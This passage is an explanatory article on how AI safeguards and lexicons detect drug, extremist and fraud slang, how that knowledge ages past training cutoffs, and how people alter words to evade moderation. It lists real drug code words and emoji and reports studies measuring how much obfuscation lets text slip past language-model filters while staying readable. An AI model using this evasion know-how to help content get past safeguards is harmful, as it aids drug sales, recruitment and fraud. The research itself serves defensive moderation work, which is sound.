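# Keeping AI safeguards current as drug, extremist and fraud slang changes

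## How safeguards come to know harmful words, and how that knowledge ages

AI chatbots and online platforms rely on safeguards, which are components that recognise harmful text and refuse, block or flag it. A safeguard may be part of the AI model that answers the user (the main model) or a separate program that checks what goes in and what comes out. Both kinds need to recognise the vocabulary people use to sell drugs, recruit for extremist movements or run frauds, much of which is slang. Some of this slang changes naturally over time, and some is algospeak, wording that people change on purpose so that automated moderation will not recognise it. A safeguard built on last year's words will therefore miss some new ones unless somebody updates it.

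Recognizing a harmful word involves telling its meanings apart. "Smack" usually means to hit something, but it is also a name for heroin. This makes it a code word, which is an ordinary-looking word, spelling or emoji that has a hidden meaning within a group. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, searched a random 1% of the tweets from September 2022 and found 5,895 that contained "smack", of which fewer than one in a hundred were related to opioids.

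A keyword list, or lexicon, identifies words by spelling alone. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) publishes such a list for police officers, *Slang Terms and Code Words* (2018), which has "smack" under heroin. Software that matches posts against the list will flag all 5,895 tweets, because the entry doesn't distinguish the heroin sense from the everyday one. If the maintainers delete the entry, the software will miss every heroin tweet that contains no other listed word.

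A trained classifier needs examples of how words are used. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, built one starting from 46 unambiguous drug names. Their program collected forum sentences containing those names, then labelled the names as drug words and other nouns as harmless. It replaced each labelled word with a blank and trained a small language model to predict, from the rest of the sentence, whether the blank held a drug word. A second component uses the word's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways, and the final score is a weighted average of the two components' results. Because the first component uses only the surrounding words, the system can flag slang that is on no list. On average, it found 4.23 times as many different drug terms as the list-building methods that Song and colleagues compared it with.

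A chatbot needs no special preparation if its general training text contained "smack" in both senses. If the word is new to it, it has to rely on context. Carpenter and colleagues tested this by replacing eight slang terms with the names of Pokémon characters in 160 real tweets, half of them about opioids. Four chatbots (GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) still recognised 59% of the opioid tweets on average and wrongly flagged very few of the others. That is a good result for words with no history as drug slang, but it slightly overstates how well the models handle new slang, because each tweet contained only one new term and the familiar language around it provided many clues.

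### Where the knowledge sits

In the chatbot, the meaning of "smack" is stored in the main model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model writes. To add a new word, a developer has to train the model further. Continual fine-tuning means doing this repeatedly, on newer examples each time.

The meaning of harmful words can also be stored in a separate classifier, a model or rule set that judges whether text is harmful. Its owner can change it without changing the main model. Anthropic's most capable public model uses such safeguards. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, an older, less capable model answers many of the queries that the cybersecurity or biology safeguards flag. Anthropic also revised the biology safeguards of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, after its release to reduce false alarms.

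The remaining place to keep knowledge of harmful words is an outside store, such as a lexicon, a file of definitions or a search engine, which the system consults when it makes a decision. This step is called retrieval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer's specification page, lists web search and file search among the model's tools. Both are general-purpose, but a company could use them to give the model current slang. The same page lists fine-tuning as unsupported, so a company that builds its product on GPT-6 Astra cannot train new slang into the model's weights and has to put it in a classifier or a store.

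Real systems keep this knowledge in more than one of these places. Running a commercial chatbot over a whole month of tweets is expensive, so Carpenter and colleagues used a short list of terms to pick out candidate tweets and had the chatbot judge only those. This arrangement misses any harmful tweet that contains no listed word, because the tweet never reaches the chatbot. Retrieval, continual fine-tuning and updating a separate classifier put new knowledge in different places, and an operator can use all three at once. They also fail in different ways. Further training can make a model lose some of its earlier abilities or refusals, which researchers call forgetting. Any method that draws on public text can be poisoned by someone who plants false examples in the data used to update the safeguard.

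### How words change

New words are the most visible kind of change. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), a study of 20 language models and changing hate speech, separates names for new things ("long covid") from words built from older ones ("doomscrolling"). A lexicon misses a new word until someone adds it. A language model may work out what the word means, but not reliably. In 341 pairs of sentences, the study replaced a single older word with a recent word, or a word in a recent sense, that meant the same thing. GPT-4o changed its judgment of whether the sentence was hateful in 9.4% of the pairs. Such a change, called a label flip, signals an error because both sentences have the same meaning.

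Old words also acquire new meanings. "Gammon", a kind of ham, became a political insult. "Ice" is crack cocaine or methamphetamine in the DEA's list, and more recently also a petrol or diesel vehicle. This kind of change is harder to notice because the safeguard already has an interpretation for the word. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that models favour the older sense because their training text contains more evidence for it. A word can also have several hidden meanings at once. The DEA lists "coffee" under both heroin and LSD, and "shoes" under fentanyl, heroin and marijuana. Sometimes the new meaning belongs to a whole phrase. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) gives "dog food" for heroin and "Chinese tobacco" for opium, and its detection program tended to pick out only one word of such a phrase.

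Respellings and emoji express an existing meaning in a new form. A list that contains only "cocaine" misses "cokaine", though any human reader understands it. Emoji need more explanation. In a bulletin to parents, the DEA lists a banana as a sign for counterfeit oxycodone pills and an 8-ball as a sign for cocaine. The DEA's current guide, *Emoji Drug Code* (2026), warns that its list is not all-inclusive.

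A word can also become more offensive without changing its form or what it refers to, as some terms for Asian people did during the coronavirus pandemic. Maintainers then have to revise their judgement of an existing entry rather than add a new one. Conversely, a harmful word can become harmless, for instance when the targets of a slur reclaim it. A safeguard that keeps the old label will then block posts by the people it was meant to protect. These changes often overlap. "Gammon" shifted in meaning, topic and tone together, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues did not try to measure the shifts separately.

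### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training text ends, so slang that arose later cannot be in its weights. Developers publish these dates, sometimes as a "knowledge cutoff". The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's specification page, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The launch date of GPT-6 Astra, which was first released only to selected customers, is from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

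| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 to 6 months |

The gap is smallest at release and grows while the model is in service. Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its newest training text will be more than fourteen months old.

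A single cutoff date can also mislead. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, more than a year before the official cutoff. Anthropic distinguishes the training cutoff from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic still offered in September 2026, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. Training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, so it is likely to contain few examples of slang coined then.

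Separate classifiers also have cutoffs, which can be much older. Song and colleagues published their drug classifier in 2025 but trained it on Reddit posts up to December 2017 and forum posts from Silk Road, an online drug market, up to October 2013. An outside store has no training cutoff and is as current as its last edit.

### Measuring what a safeguard catches

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the safeguard flags. Carpenter and colleagues found 492 tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a brand of make-up. Of these, 33 (6.7%) concerned opioids. The table compares a keyword list that flags all 492 tweets with a classifier whose counts are invented.

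| | Keyword list | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid tweets flagged | 33 | 27 |
| Opioid tweets missed | 0 | 6 |
| Other tweets flagged (false alarms) | 459 | 3 |
| Other tweets let through | 0 | 456 |
| Precision | 33 / 492 = 0.07 | 27 / 30 = 0.90 |
| Recall | 33 / 33 = 1.00 | 27 / 33 = 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high, so the list scores poorly despite its perfect recall. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when harmful texts are rare. A safeguard that flagged nothing would be right about 93% of these tweets. For "smack", the list could reach an F1 of at most 0.009, which implies that fewer than 30 of the 5,895 tweets were about opioids. The chatbots scored between 0.540 and 0.862 on "smack" and between 0.824 and 0.972 on "fenty".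 All were scored against one author's labels, and a second author who labelled 2,000 of the study's tweets agreed only moderately to substantially. Small differences between the chatbots therefore mean little, but the gap between the chatbots and the list is far too large for labelling disagreements to explain.

Many classifiers give each text a score, and their operators choose the threshold above which a text gets flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The precision-recall curve plots this trade-off at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve summarizes it in one number. A perfect classifier has an area of 1. One that scores texts at random has an area roughly equal to the share of harmful texts in the sample, which is about 0.07 for the "fenty" tweets.

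None of these numbers measures ageing if the training and test texts come from the same period. To measure it, researchers need a time-split test, in which they build the safeguard on text from before a chosen date and score it on text from after that date.

### Turnover, coverage and half-life

Turnover is the rate at which terms enter and leave a vocabulary. Coverage is the share of harmful mentions, rather than distinct words, that a lexicon or safeguard recognises. Coverage can fall by much more or much less than turnover suggests, because a few words usually account for most mentions. Suppose that in an invented vocabulary of 100 code words, the ten most common make up 80% of mentions and the other 90 share the rest equally. If 45 of the rare words are replaced by new ones in a year, turnover is 45%, but a list that was complete at the start still covers 90% of mentions. If users instead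 replace one common word that made up 20% of mentions, turnover is only 1%, but coverage falls to 80%.

The length of a slang list is weak evidence of how well it works. The DEA's list of drug slang grew from seven pages to 125 in just over a year, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *From Abajo to Z-Bars* (2018) reported, and drug slang can hardly have grown that fast. Some entries were very old. VICE News' *The DEA's list of drug slang is hilarious and bizarre* described "reefer", for marijuana, as a word nobody had used since the 1960s. An outdated entry doesn't reduce a list's coverage, but it keeps causing false alarms if the word also has an innocent meaning.

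If a list loses a constant fraction *r* of its remaining coverage each month, a starting coverage of *C* falls to *C* × (1 − *r*)^*t* after *t* months. For example, a list that starts at 90% of mentions and loses 5% of its remaining coverage each month (both figures are invented) covers 0.90 × 0.95^12, or about 49%, after a year. Coverage halves every ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*) months, about 13.5 in this example, regardless of where it started. This half-life would be 34 months at a monthly loss of 2%, and under seven months at 10%.

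By the same arithmetic, the list's maintainers would have to add terms worth 4.5 percentage points of coverage every month to hold it at 90%. A constant rate is a simplification, since losing one very common word can cause several months' worth of decline at once.

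## Why filtered words are replaced, and what slows their replacement

How fast a lexicon loses coverage depends on how often people have a reason to change their words. One reason is to avoid detection, and another is to mark who belongs. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied over two million Instagram posts from a community that shares content promoting eating disorders. They describe unusual spelling as a practice that builds solidarity and separates members from outsiders. People may also adopt a new word to show that they know a community's latest trends, as Stewart and Eisenstein (2018) note in *Making "fetch" happen*.

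Other pressures keep words in use. A dealer who renames a drug loses sales if buyers don't recognise the new name, and a movement that wants recruits has to make sense to newcomers. A group's core terms also carry status, which gives members a reason to keep them. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators and found that they changed words to get past moderation they considered unjustified, but also wanted their intended audience to find the videos.

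### Respelled tags on Instagram

In an early case that researchers measured, Instagram banned searches for several hashtags used by pro-eating-disorder communities and put content advisories on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in *#thyghgapp* and found that users respelled the moderated tags, and that the communities that adopted the new spellings grew stronger. The paper's title is one such respelling, of "thigh gap". *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) gives another example, #proanaa for #proana ("pro-anorexia").

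Stewart and colleagues found that respelling became more frequent over time. By 2018 some users had stopped using hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which left a lexicon nothing to match in their posts.

These studies follow a single platform and can't show how the communities would have developed without the bans, so they don't show that moderation was useless. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared eating-disorder discussions on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed toxic echo chambers to form and amplify pro-anorexia rhetoric. The platforms differ in many ways besides moderation, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that filtering only makes such communities stronger.

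### Filters that people only suspect

People also replace words that may not be filtered. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, analysed the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao counted only alterations in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters, such as writing half of the word for "elf" as the letter L. Zhao used GPT-4o to find possible altered terms and their originals, then checked them by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 terms.

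About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered term. Creators altered words about killing most often, in 5.5% of mentions, followed by words about poison and drugs, at 4.3%. Even for killing, a word list containing only the ordinary forms would recognise more than 94% of the mentions Zhao counted. It would recognise a smaller share of all mentions, because Zhao left out emoji, omitted words and euphemisms.

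To find out what creators were worried about, Zhao restored a 5% sample of the captions to their original wording and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check text before posting. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, along with thousands of terms that creators had mostly left alone. Creators' beliefs about which words were forbidden evidently did not match what the tools flagged.

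A Douyin vice president dismissed as rumour the belief that creators must replace the word for "money" with the character for "rice", and the company said it had never required such substitutions, according to China Media Project's *Don't You Dare Say WeChat* (2022). Many users did not believe this, and one commented that certain words were allowed but reduced a video's views. Zhao concludes that what creators believe about moderation matters more than what platforms moderate. Zhao's study didn't measure Douyin's actual restrictions, so it cannot settle whether the creators were wrong. Even a mistaken belief is enough to change vocabulary, so removing a filter may not bring the old words back if people think it is still there.

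Creators altered words less often in videos that contained a paid advertisement, although Zhao had predicted that they would be more cautious because they had more to lose. Their alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower than in other videos, after allowing for differences between channels and for caption length. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, it was 3.11 points lower.

The average combines opposite results for different topics. Creators altered superlatives such as "most" and "first" in 3.0% of mentions in videos with advertisements, compared with 2.2% in the same channels' other videos from the same days. China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims, and Douyin warns merchants about them. For words about drugs and poison, the rate was lower in videos with advertisements, at 2.6% compared with 5.4%. Creators with a sponsor may have concentrated on rules they knew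 existed. However, only 498 videos contained advertisements, and Zhao could not explain why creators altered words on the other topics less often.

### Turnover without a filter

Slang comes and goes even where nobody filters it. In 1.6 billion Reddit comments from June 2013 to May 2016, Stewart and Eisenstein identified 1,120 nonstandard words whose use grew steadily, such as "tbh" (to be honest), and 530 whose use rose and then declined, such as "rekd" (wrecked).

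Words that appeared in a wider range of contexts were more likely to grow in use. For each word, the researchers counted the distinct three-word sequences containing it and compared the total with what its frequency would predict. Words in the top tenth on this measure had a nearly 70% estimated chance of being growing words, against less than 40% in the bottom tenth. The analysis used equal numbers of growing and declining words, so a random guess would have been right half the time. Being spread across many Reddit communities raised the chance to 60% at most, and being spread across many users or threads mattered less. "Kinda", which grew, appeared in a wider range of contexts for its frequency than "sorta", which declined.

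In the study, 108 of the 191 respellings (57%) were declining words, compared with 32% of all the words. A respelling adds no meaning, so people may return to the standard form when the novelty wears off. A filter on the standard form makes returning harder, which could explain why the Instagram communities moved on to further variants instead. Neither study tested this.

The comparison is limited because Stewart and Eisenstein considered only the 100,000 most frequent words, which excludes rare code words. They also selected words because their use was rising or falling, so their counts don't give a rate of turnover. Their results still show that some of the turnover in drug or extremist slang would probably happen without any safeguard.

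### The threshold of understanding

The need to be understood limits replacement, and Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, try to measure that limit. They propose that as a writer alters more of a message, fewer readers recover its meaning and a safeguard becomes less likely to flag it. They model the share of readers who understand as an S-shaped curve:

*U*(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(*α*(*d* − *β*)))

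Here *d* is the amount of alteration, *α* determines how steeply understanding falls, and *β* is the amount at which half of readers no longer understand the message. A message's individual threshold is the smallest *d* at which fewer than half of readers understand it. The average of these thresholds over many messages is the Majority Understandable Modulation threshold. A writer who wants to reach readers and avoid detection has to balance *U*(*d*) against the probability of being flagged. According to the researchers, the best balance is usually just below the threshold.

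The threshold depends on the audience as well as the text. People who share references or have seen a code before can understand more heavily altered text, so their *β* is higher. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, report a similar dependence in 13,780 Reddit posts about climate change. General readers could recognise euphemistic labels, but recognising misused scientific jargon took expertise.

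To test their model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. They had GPT-4o choose the six words in each sentence that most influenced its verdict. A researcher then altered these words one after another, starting with the most influential, up to about half the sentence. Using seven strategies, including respelling, emoji and code words, at five levels of alteration produced 700 texts.

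Seven language models were given two linked tests. In the detection test, each model judged whether a text contained misinformation. In the understanding test, it tried to restore the altered words, and a restoration at least 95% similar to the original counted as correct. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding fell in 33.

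The strategy generally mattered more than the model. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the sentences at the highest level of character substitution and could restore most of the words. Code words were much harder for the models. The table gives the estimated number of code words at which each model fell to 50% on each test.

| Model | Restoring the words | Detecting misinformation |
|---|---|---|
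| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.50 | 2.23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.17 | 1.67 |

An estimate below 1 means one code word was enough to push the model under 50%. The S-shaped curves fitted the code-word results well, but the exact values are uncertain. For example, the paper also gives 2.71 as GPT-4o-mini's detection figure. It is inconsistent about the threshold too, which it defines by understanding but marks on a chart at the point where most models stop detecting.

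All seven models could still flag sentences after they could no longer fully decode them, presumably by using the remaining words. In Carpenter and colleagues' test with Pokémon names, the chatbots also often recognised opioid tweets without knowing the new term. If human readers behaved like these models, a message filled with unfamiliar code words would stop making sense to its audience before it got past the filter.

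The experiment cannot show that they do, because no people took part. The code words were also new to the models, whereas members of a real group have had time to learn theirs. The models had to restore the exact word, which is harder than getting the gist, so the figures may understate how much even the models understood. The sentences covered one topic in one language, without the surrounding conversation that would help a real reader. All seven models are older than those in the previous section's table of training cutoffs, and newer models may decode more.

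### How far a code word can drift

The threshold limits how much a vocabulary can change at once, but not how much it can change over several years. Suppose an audience can cope with one unfamiliar word per message. Once most readers have learned that word, writers can replace another. By repeating this, they could eventually replace every original word. On this reasoning, writers can replace words only as fast as their readers learn the new ones.

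A public audience learns a new word by seeing it used in posts, often with enough context to guess the meaning. The people who maintain a safeguard can collect examples from the same posts. A closed group can avoid this exposure by teaching its code privately, but then a seller or recruiter can't use the code to reach strangers.

Readers can easily understand a message with one new word, but if that word replaces a very common term, a lexicon's coverage can fall sharply. The understanding threshold therefore does not usefully limit how much coverage a lexicon can lose in a month.

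### The forms that replacements take

New code words often reuse old methods of concealment. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods into 11 classes with 33 subtypes, by how a reader gets from the visible form to the hidden meaning. It also tests whether describing the classes in a prompt helps language models find coded language in 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. The table gives the number of posts containing each class and GPT-5.4's recall without and with the descriptions.

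| Class | Example | Posts | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed letters | "dr*g" for drug | 151 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Similar sound | "not see" for Nazi | 331 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Shortening | "DV" for domestic violence | 240 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Cipher or fixed rule | "1312" for ACAB, an anti-police slogan | 63 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| New meaning for an existing sign | "accountant" for sex worker | 128 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
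| Word-building | "covidiot" | 56 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Alias for a person or organisation | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Indirect description | "passed away" for died | 135 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for cocaine | 45 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Emoji and symbols | an emoji for cannabis | 72 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Another language or script | "muerte" for death | 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

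Recall rose in every class. With the descriptions, it was lowest for existing signs with a new meaning, where the form of the word gives no clue to that meaning. Models also had difficulty with code words in Fillies and colleagues' experiment. The class figures somewhat favour the new taxonomy, because the annotators used its categories to label the posts.

The overall results don't depend on those labels. The descriptions raised accuracy from 78.5% to 84.3% for GPT-5.4, from 82.2% to 83.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 79.8% to 82.8% for DeepSeek V4. Most of the gain came from higher recall, but precision on coded posts fell slightly for GPT-5.4 and by about four percentage points for Claude. A taxonomy's breadth seems to matter, since two of the four older taxonomies tested made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with none. The new taxonomy also gave the best results on 800 Chinese reviews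 that other researchers had collected and labelled.

Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the English posts, 257 (14.8%) combined several methods. For instance, "161" shortens Anti-Fascist Action to AFA, then replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet. A safeguard that can decode both methods may recognise a new expression that combines them, even if that expression is on no list.

Coded language can be harmless, as "passed away" is, so a system that detects it still needs to judge harm separately. Firoozfar and colleagues found coded language in 44.8% of their sample, but they deliberately included many posts with suspected code words, so the figure doesn't show how common coded language is. They collected all their English posts between October 2025 and May 2026 and did not run a time-split test, so it is unknown how well the same descriptions would work on later posts.

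## How fast drug and fraud slang changes

Drug dealers and fraudsters have things to sell, so customers have to understand the words they use in public. Measuring how fast this vocabulary changes requires knowing when people started and stopped using each term, but most published figures record when researchers or list-makers noticed it. A term that is new to them may be decades old, so they can find many new terms even in a vocabulary that hardly changes.

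### Marijuana terms in a month of tweets

In *Detecting Novel and Emerging Drug Terms Using Natural Language Processing*, Simpson, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested whether software could find drug slang that experts had missed. They collected 82.6 million English-language tweets sent from the United States in July 2016, about 884 million words and symbols in total. They used these to train an embedding for each of 662,742 terms, based on the words that appeared within five places of it. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

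Simpson and colleagues then searched for terms with embeddings similar to those of "weed" and "ganja". To decide how similar a term had to be to count as a candidate, they asked drug researchers in Denver, Chicago and Philadelphia which names for marijuana people used there. The drug researchers supplied 35 names, 32 of which occurred in the tweets. Simpson and colleagues tried every similarity cut-off from 0.01 to 1 and chose the one that best recovered those names, treating a missed name as a worse error than a false candidate. Searching for "ganja" alone with a cut-off of 0.46 gave the best result, a list of 200 candidates.

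Two researchers checked the candidates against published slang lists, drug forums and Urban Dictionary, a website where users write the definitions. They classified 65 as names for marijuana, a precision of 32.5%. Another 50 referred to equipment or ways of using the drug, such as "bong rips", and 57 referred to other drugs. They found no clear drug meaning for the remaining 28, including "catnip".

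These errors are why people still had to review the list. An embedding represents a word by the words that tend to appear around it, and people write about "shrooms" and "mdma" in much the same sentences as marijuana. Accepting all 200 candidates as names for marijuana would have added about two wrong entries to the lexicon for every right one. Checking them was not easy either, as the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the candidates and a third had to decide the rest.

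Simpson and colleagues set aside technical terms, variant spellings and names the experts had given. They called the remaining 30 terms novel, meaning only that the experts hadn't listed them. One was "reefer", which the researchers assumed every expert knew. It was also the second most similar term to "ganja", so it was evidently still in use in 2016, although VICE News thought it was dead.

Simpson and colleagues say that several of the 30 terms seemed to have arisen only one or two months before the tweets. The clearest case is "jazz cabbage", which they date to early or mid-2016 from Urban Dictionary. That is weak evidence, because people may use a word long before anyone writes an entry for it. "Moonrock", a preparation of marijuana, goes back to about 2012. Another term, "pacc", is a respelling of "pack" that had nothing to do with moderation. Members of the Crips, a gang, spell it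 that way to avoid the letters "ck", which can stand for "Crip killer".

The method could not detect the newest words because it ignored any term that appeared fewer than ten times in a 1% sample of tweets, which corresponds to roughly a thousand appearances on the whole platform. It also missed ordinary words that only occasionally meant marijuana. For each of the experts' 32 names, two researchers read up to 200 tweets and estimated how often the name referred to the drug. The method found all 15 names that did so at least 21.8% of the time, and none of the other 17. The table gives examples.

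| Experts' name | Share of tweets about marijuana | Similarity to "ganja" | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| weed | 90.8% | 0.71 | Yes |
| pot | 33.3% | 0.49 | Yes |
| reggie | 21.8% | 0.47 | Yes |
| wax | 21.3% | 0.45 | No |
| bud | 10.3% | 0.36 | No |
| green | 1.0% | 0.25 | No |

This is because each word had a single embedding, which mostly reflected its most common meaning. The method misses code words that dealers create by giving everyday words a second meaning, so the 30 novel terms probably underrepresent them.

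One month of tweets can't show how fast slang changes. A name that people had stopped using by June 2016 would not appear in them, and Simpson and colleagues left tracking the rise and fall of terms to future work. They chose marijuana because people discuss it openly and often. In trial runs, heroin and methamphetamine seemed to come up too rarely on Twitter for the method to work, so the results may not apply to the drugs that sellers have most reason to disguise.

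### Two editions of the DEA's list

Comparing successive editions of the same list might be a more direct way to measure turnover. The DEA published *Drug Slang Code Words* in May 2017 and replaced it in July 2018 with the much longer edition described earlier. The table compares the entries for six drugs, counting each name once per drug.

| Drug | Names in 2017 | Dropped | Added | Names in 2018 |
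|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 231 | 0 | 47 | 278 |
| Fentanyl | 31 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Ketamine | 13 | 0 | 12 | 25 |
| Oxycodone | 9 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marijuana concentrates | 12 | 3 | 34 | 43 |
| Psilocybin mushrooms | 11 | 1 | 13 | 23 |

The DEA added many names to its list and dropped almost none. It kept all 231 names for heroin over 14 months, although drug users very probably stopped using at least one of them in that time. The compilers probably had no routine for removing old names, or saw no reason to remove them. The list is meant to help police officers understand what they hear and read, and an old name does little harm for that purpose.

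Counting the additions would overstate the number of new words, because some were already listed under another drug in the 2017 edition. Three of the ten names added for oxycodone ("512s", "hillbilly heroin" and "kickers") had been listed under Percocet, a medicine that contains oxycodone. "Blonde", "food" and "snowflake" were already on the cocaine list and stayed there when they were added to the fentanyl list. Dealers may have begun to use these three names for fentanyl, which would give the words an additional meaning. A safeguard that flagged every name on the 2017 list would already have caught them, though it might have reported the wrong drug.

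The DEA added some terms long after they came into use. It first listed "moon rocks" as a marijuana product in 2018, about six years after the product appeared and two years after Simpson and colleagues found the name in tweets. "Jazz cabbage" is in neither edition's marijuana list. Whether a term counts as novel also depends on which list a researcher compares it with. The DEA's 2017 list already had "broccoli" and "gorilla glue", two of the terms that Simpson and colleagues counted as novel because their own experts hadn't mentioned them.

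The few deletions are just as hard to interpret. The 2018 mushroom list is missing one name, "shrooms", which is still the everyday word for them. The DEA also dropped "wacky tobacky" for marijuana and "strawberry fields" for LSD. It prints additions in italics but does not list or explain its deletions, so a reader can't tell whether a word died out or was removed by mistake.

A few of the new entries reflect changes in the drugs themselves. The 2018 edition has "fuf" for furanyl fentanyl, a chemical relative of fentanyl, and a new section for the synthetic opioid U-47700, with the names "pink", "pinky" and "U4". People name new products whether or not they are trying to hide them, so some growth in drug vocabulary follows the supply of drugs and would continue even if platforms stopped filtering.

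### Two hundred thousand opioid mentions

Holbrook, Wiskur and Nagykaldi (2024) also used embeddings in *Discovering opioid slang on social media*, but trained them on Reddit discussions. They report that including slang added 200,000 "specific mentions" of opioid drugs. They also report a 200% increase in the number of drug-related terms over existing datasets.

The first figure counts mentions, meaning every occurrence of a term, so a single slang word that people wrote 200,000 times would account for all of them. If Holbrook and colleagues had added 200,000 distinct terms, and this was a 200% increase, the existing datasets would have contained 100,000 terms. The DEA's 2017 list has fewer than 2,000. A 200% increase means that the number of terms tripled, which is much less remarkable if the starting list was short. A list of 100 terms, for example, would grow to 300.

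Coverage depends more on mentions than on distinct words, but calculating it also requires knowing how often people used the names already on the old list. Two invented figures show the difference this makes. If people had mentioned opioids by those names 100,000 times, the old list would have covered a third of the 300,000 total mentions. If they had done so a million times, it would have covered 83% of 1.2 million. The calculation also assumes that the 200,000 added mentions were really about opioids. That assumption may be wrong, since most of the candidates from Simpson and colleagues' embeddings were not names for the drug they were looking for.

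Neither of Holbrook and colleagues' figures shows when the terms came into use. A lexicon may triple in size because the old one was incomplete, even if the vocabulary hasn't changed since it was compiled.

### A year of Thai drug advertisements

Drug advertisements show the language sellers use more directly than general discussion does. Thaikla, Oo and colleagues (2026), in *Illicit drug marketing on social media in Thailand*, analysed 6,446 public posts from January to December 2025, most of them on X. They found slang or a substituted keyword in 74.2% of the posts and emoji standing for drugs or their use in 28.6%. Some sellers offered mixtures of drugs under names such as "Happy Water" and "Collagen".

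These percentages don't measure how much of the slang was new. One of the study's examples is "ice" for methamphetamine, which the DEA had listed by 2017. The percentages may also overstate how common coded wording is in Thai drug advertisements overall, because the researchers found posts mainly by searching for terms in a lexicon that included slang, code words and emoji. An advertisement was therefore more likely to enter the sample if it contained a code they already knew. They also collected posts that the platforms recommended, which could contain unfamiliar codes, but only if the recommendations were linked to an earlier search.

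Thaikla and colleagues built the lexicon from earlier monitoring, published research and preliminary observation. During preliminary screening, they added new slang, spellings and emoji they noticed after confirming that sellers used them. They do not report how many terms they added or when each came into use. Once collection began, they searched every day and kept the search terms as consistent as they could. This makes the platforms easier to compare but is poorly suited to detecting new terms. They acknowledge that changing codes may have caused them to miss some posts.

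In 41.8% of the posts, sellers directed customers elsewhere, for example to a private inbox or an account on the messaging service LINE. The study covered only public posts, so it can't show whether the wording changed faster in private, where it no longer had to make sense to strangers.

### Jargon on crime forums

Fraudsters use slang with each other, such as on forums where they buy stolen data, hacking tools and advice. Scam messages have to be clear to victims who don't know the slang, so safeguards that screen scam calls or messages deal mostly with ordinary language. Research on how the slang changes draws mainly on these forums, and much of it covers cybercrime in general, not just fraud.

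*Reading Thieves' Cant* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes Cantreader, a program for finding innocent-looking words with criminal meanings. The team used archived threads from Silk Road and from three forums devoted to hacking and stolen data: Darkode, Hack Forums and Nulled. The archives run from 2008 to 2016, although no forum covers the whole period.

Cantreader compares how people use a word on a crime forum with how they use it on Reddit. On Reddit, "popcorn" appears with words about food, and on Silk Road with words about marijuana. Embeddings trained separately on each site would not be comparable, because training begins from random numbers. When Yuan and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same text, the two embeddings of a word had an average similarity of only 0.49. They instead trained one network on both the forum and Reddit collections, giving each word a separate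 embedding for each collection. When they used the same text for both collections, the average similarity rose to 0.98.

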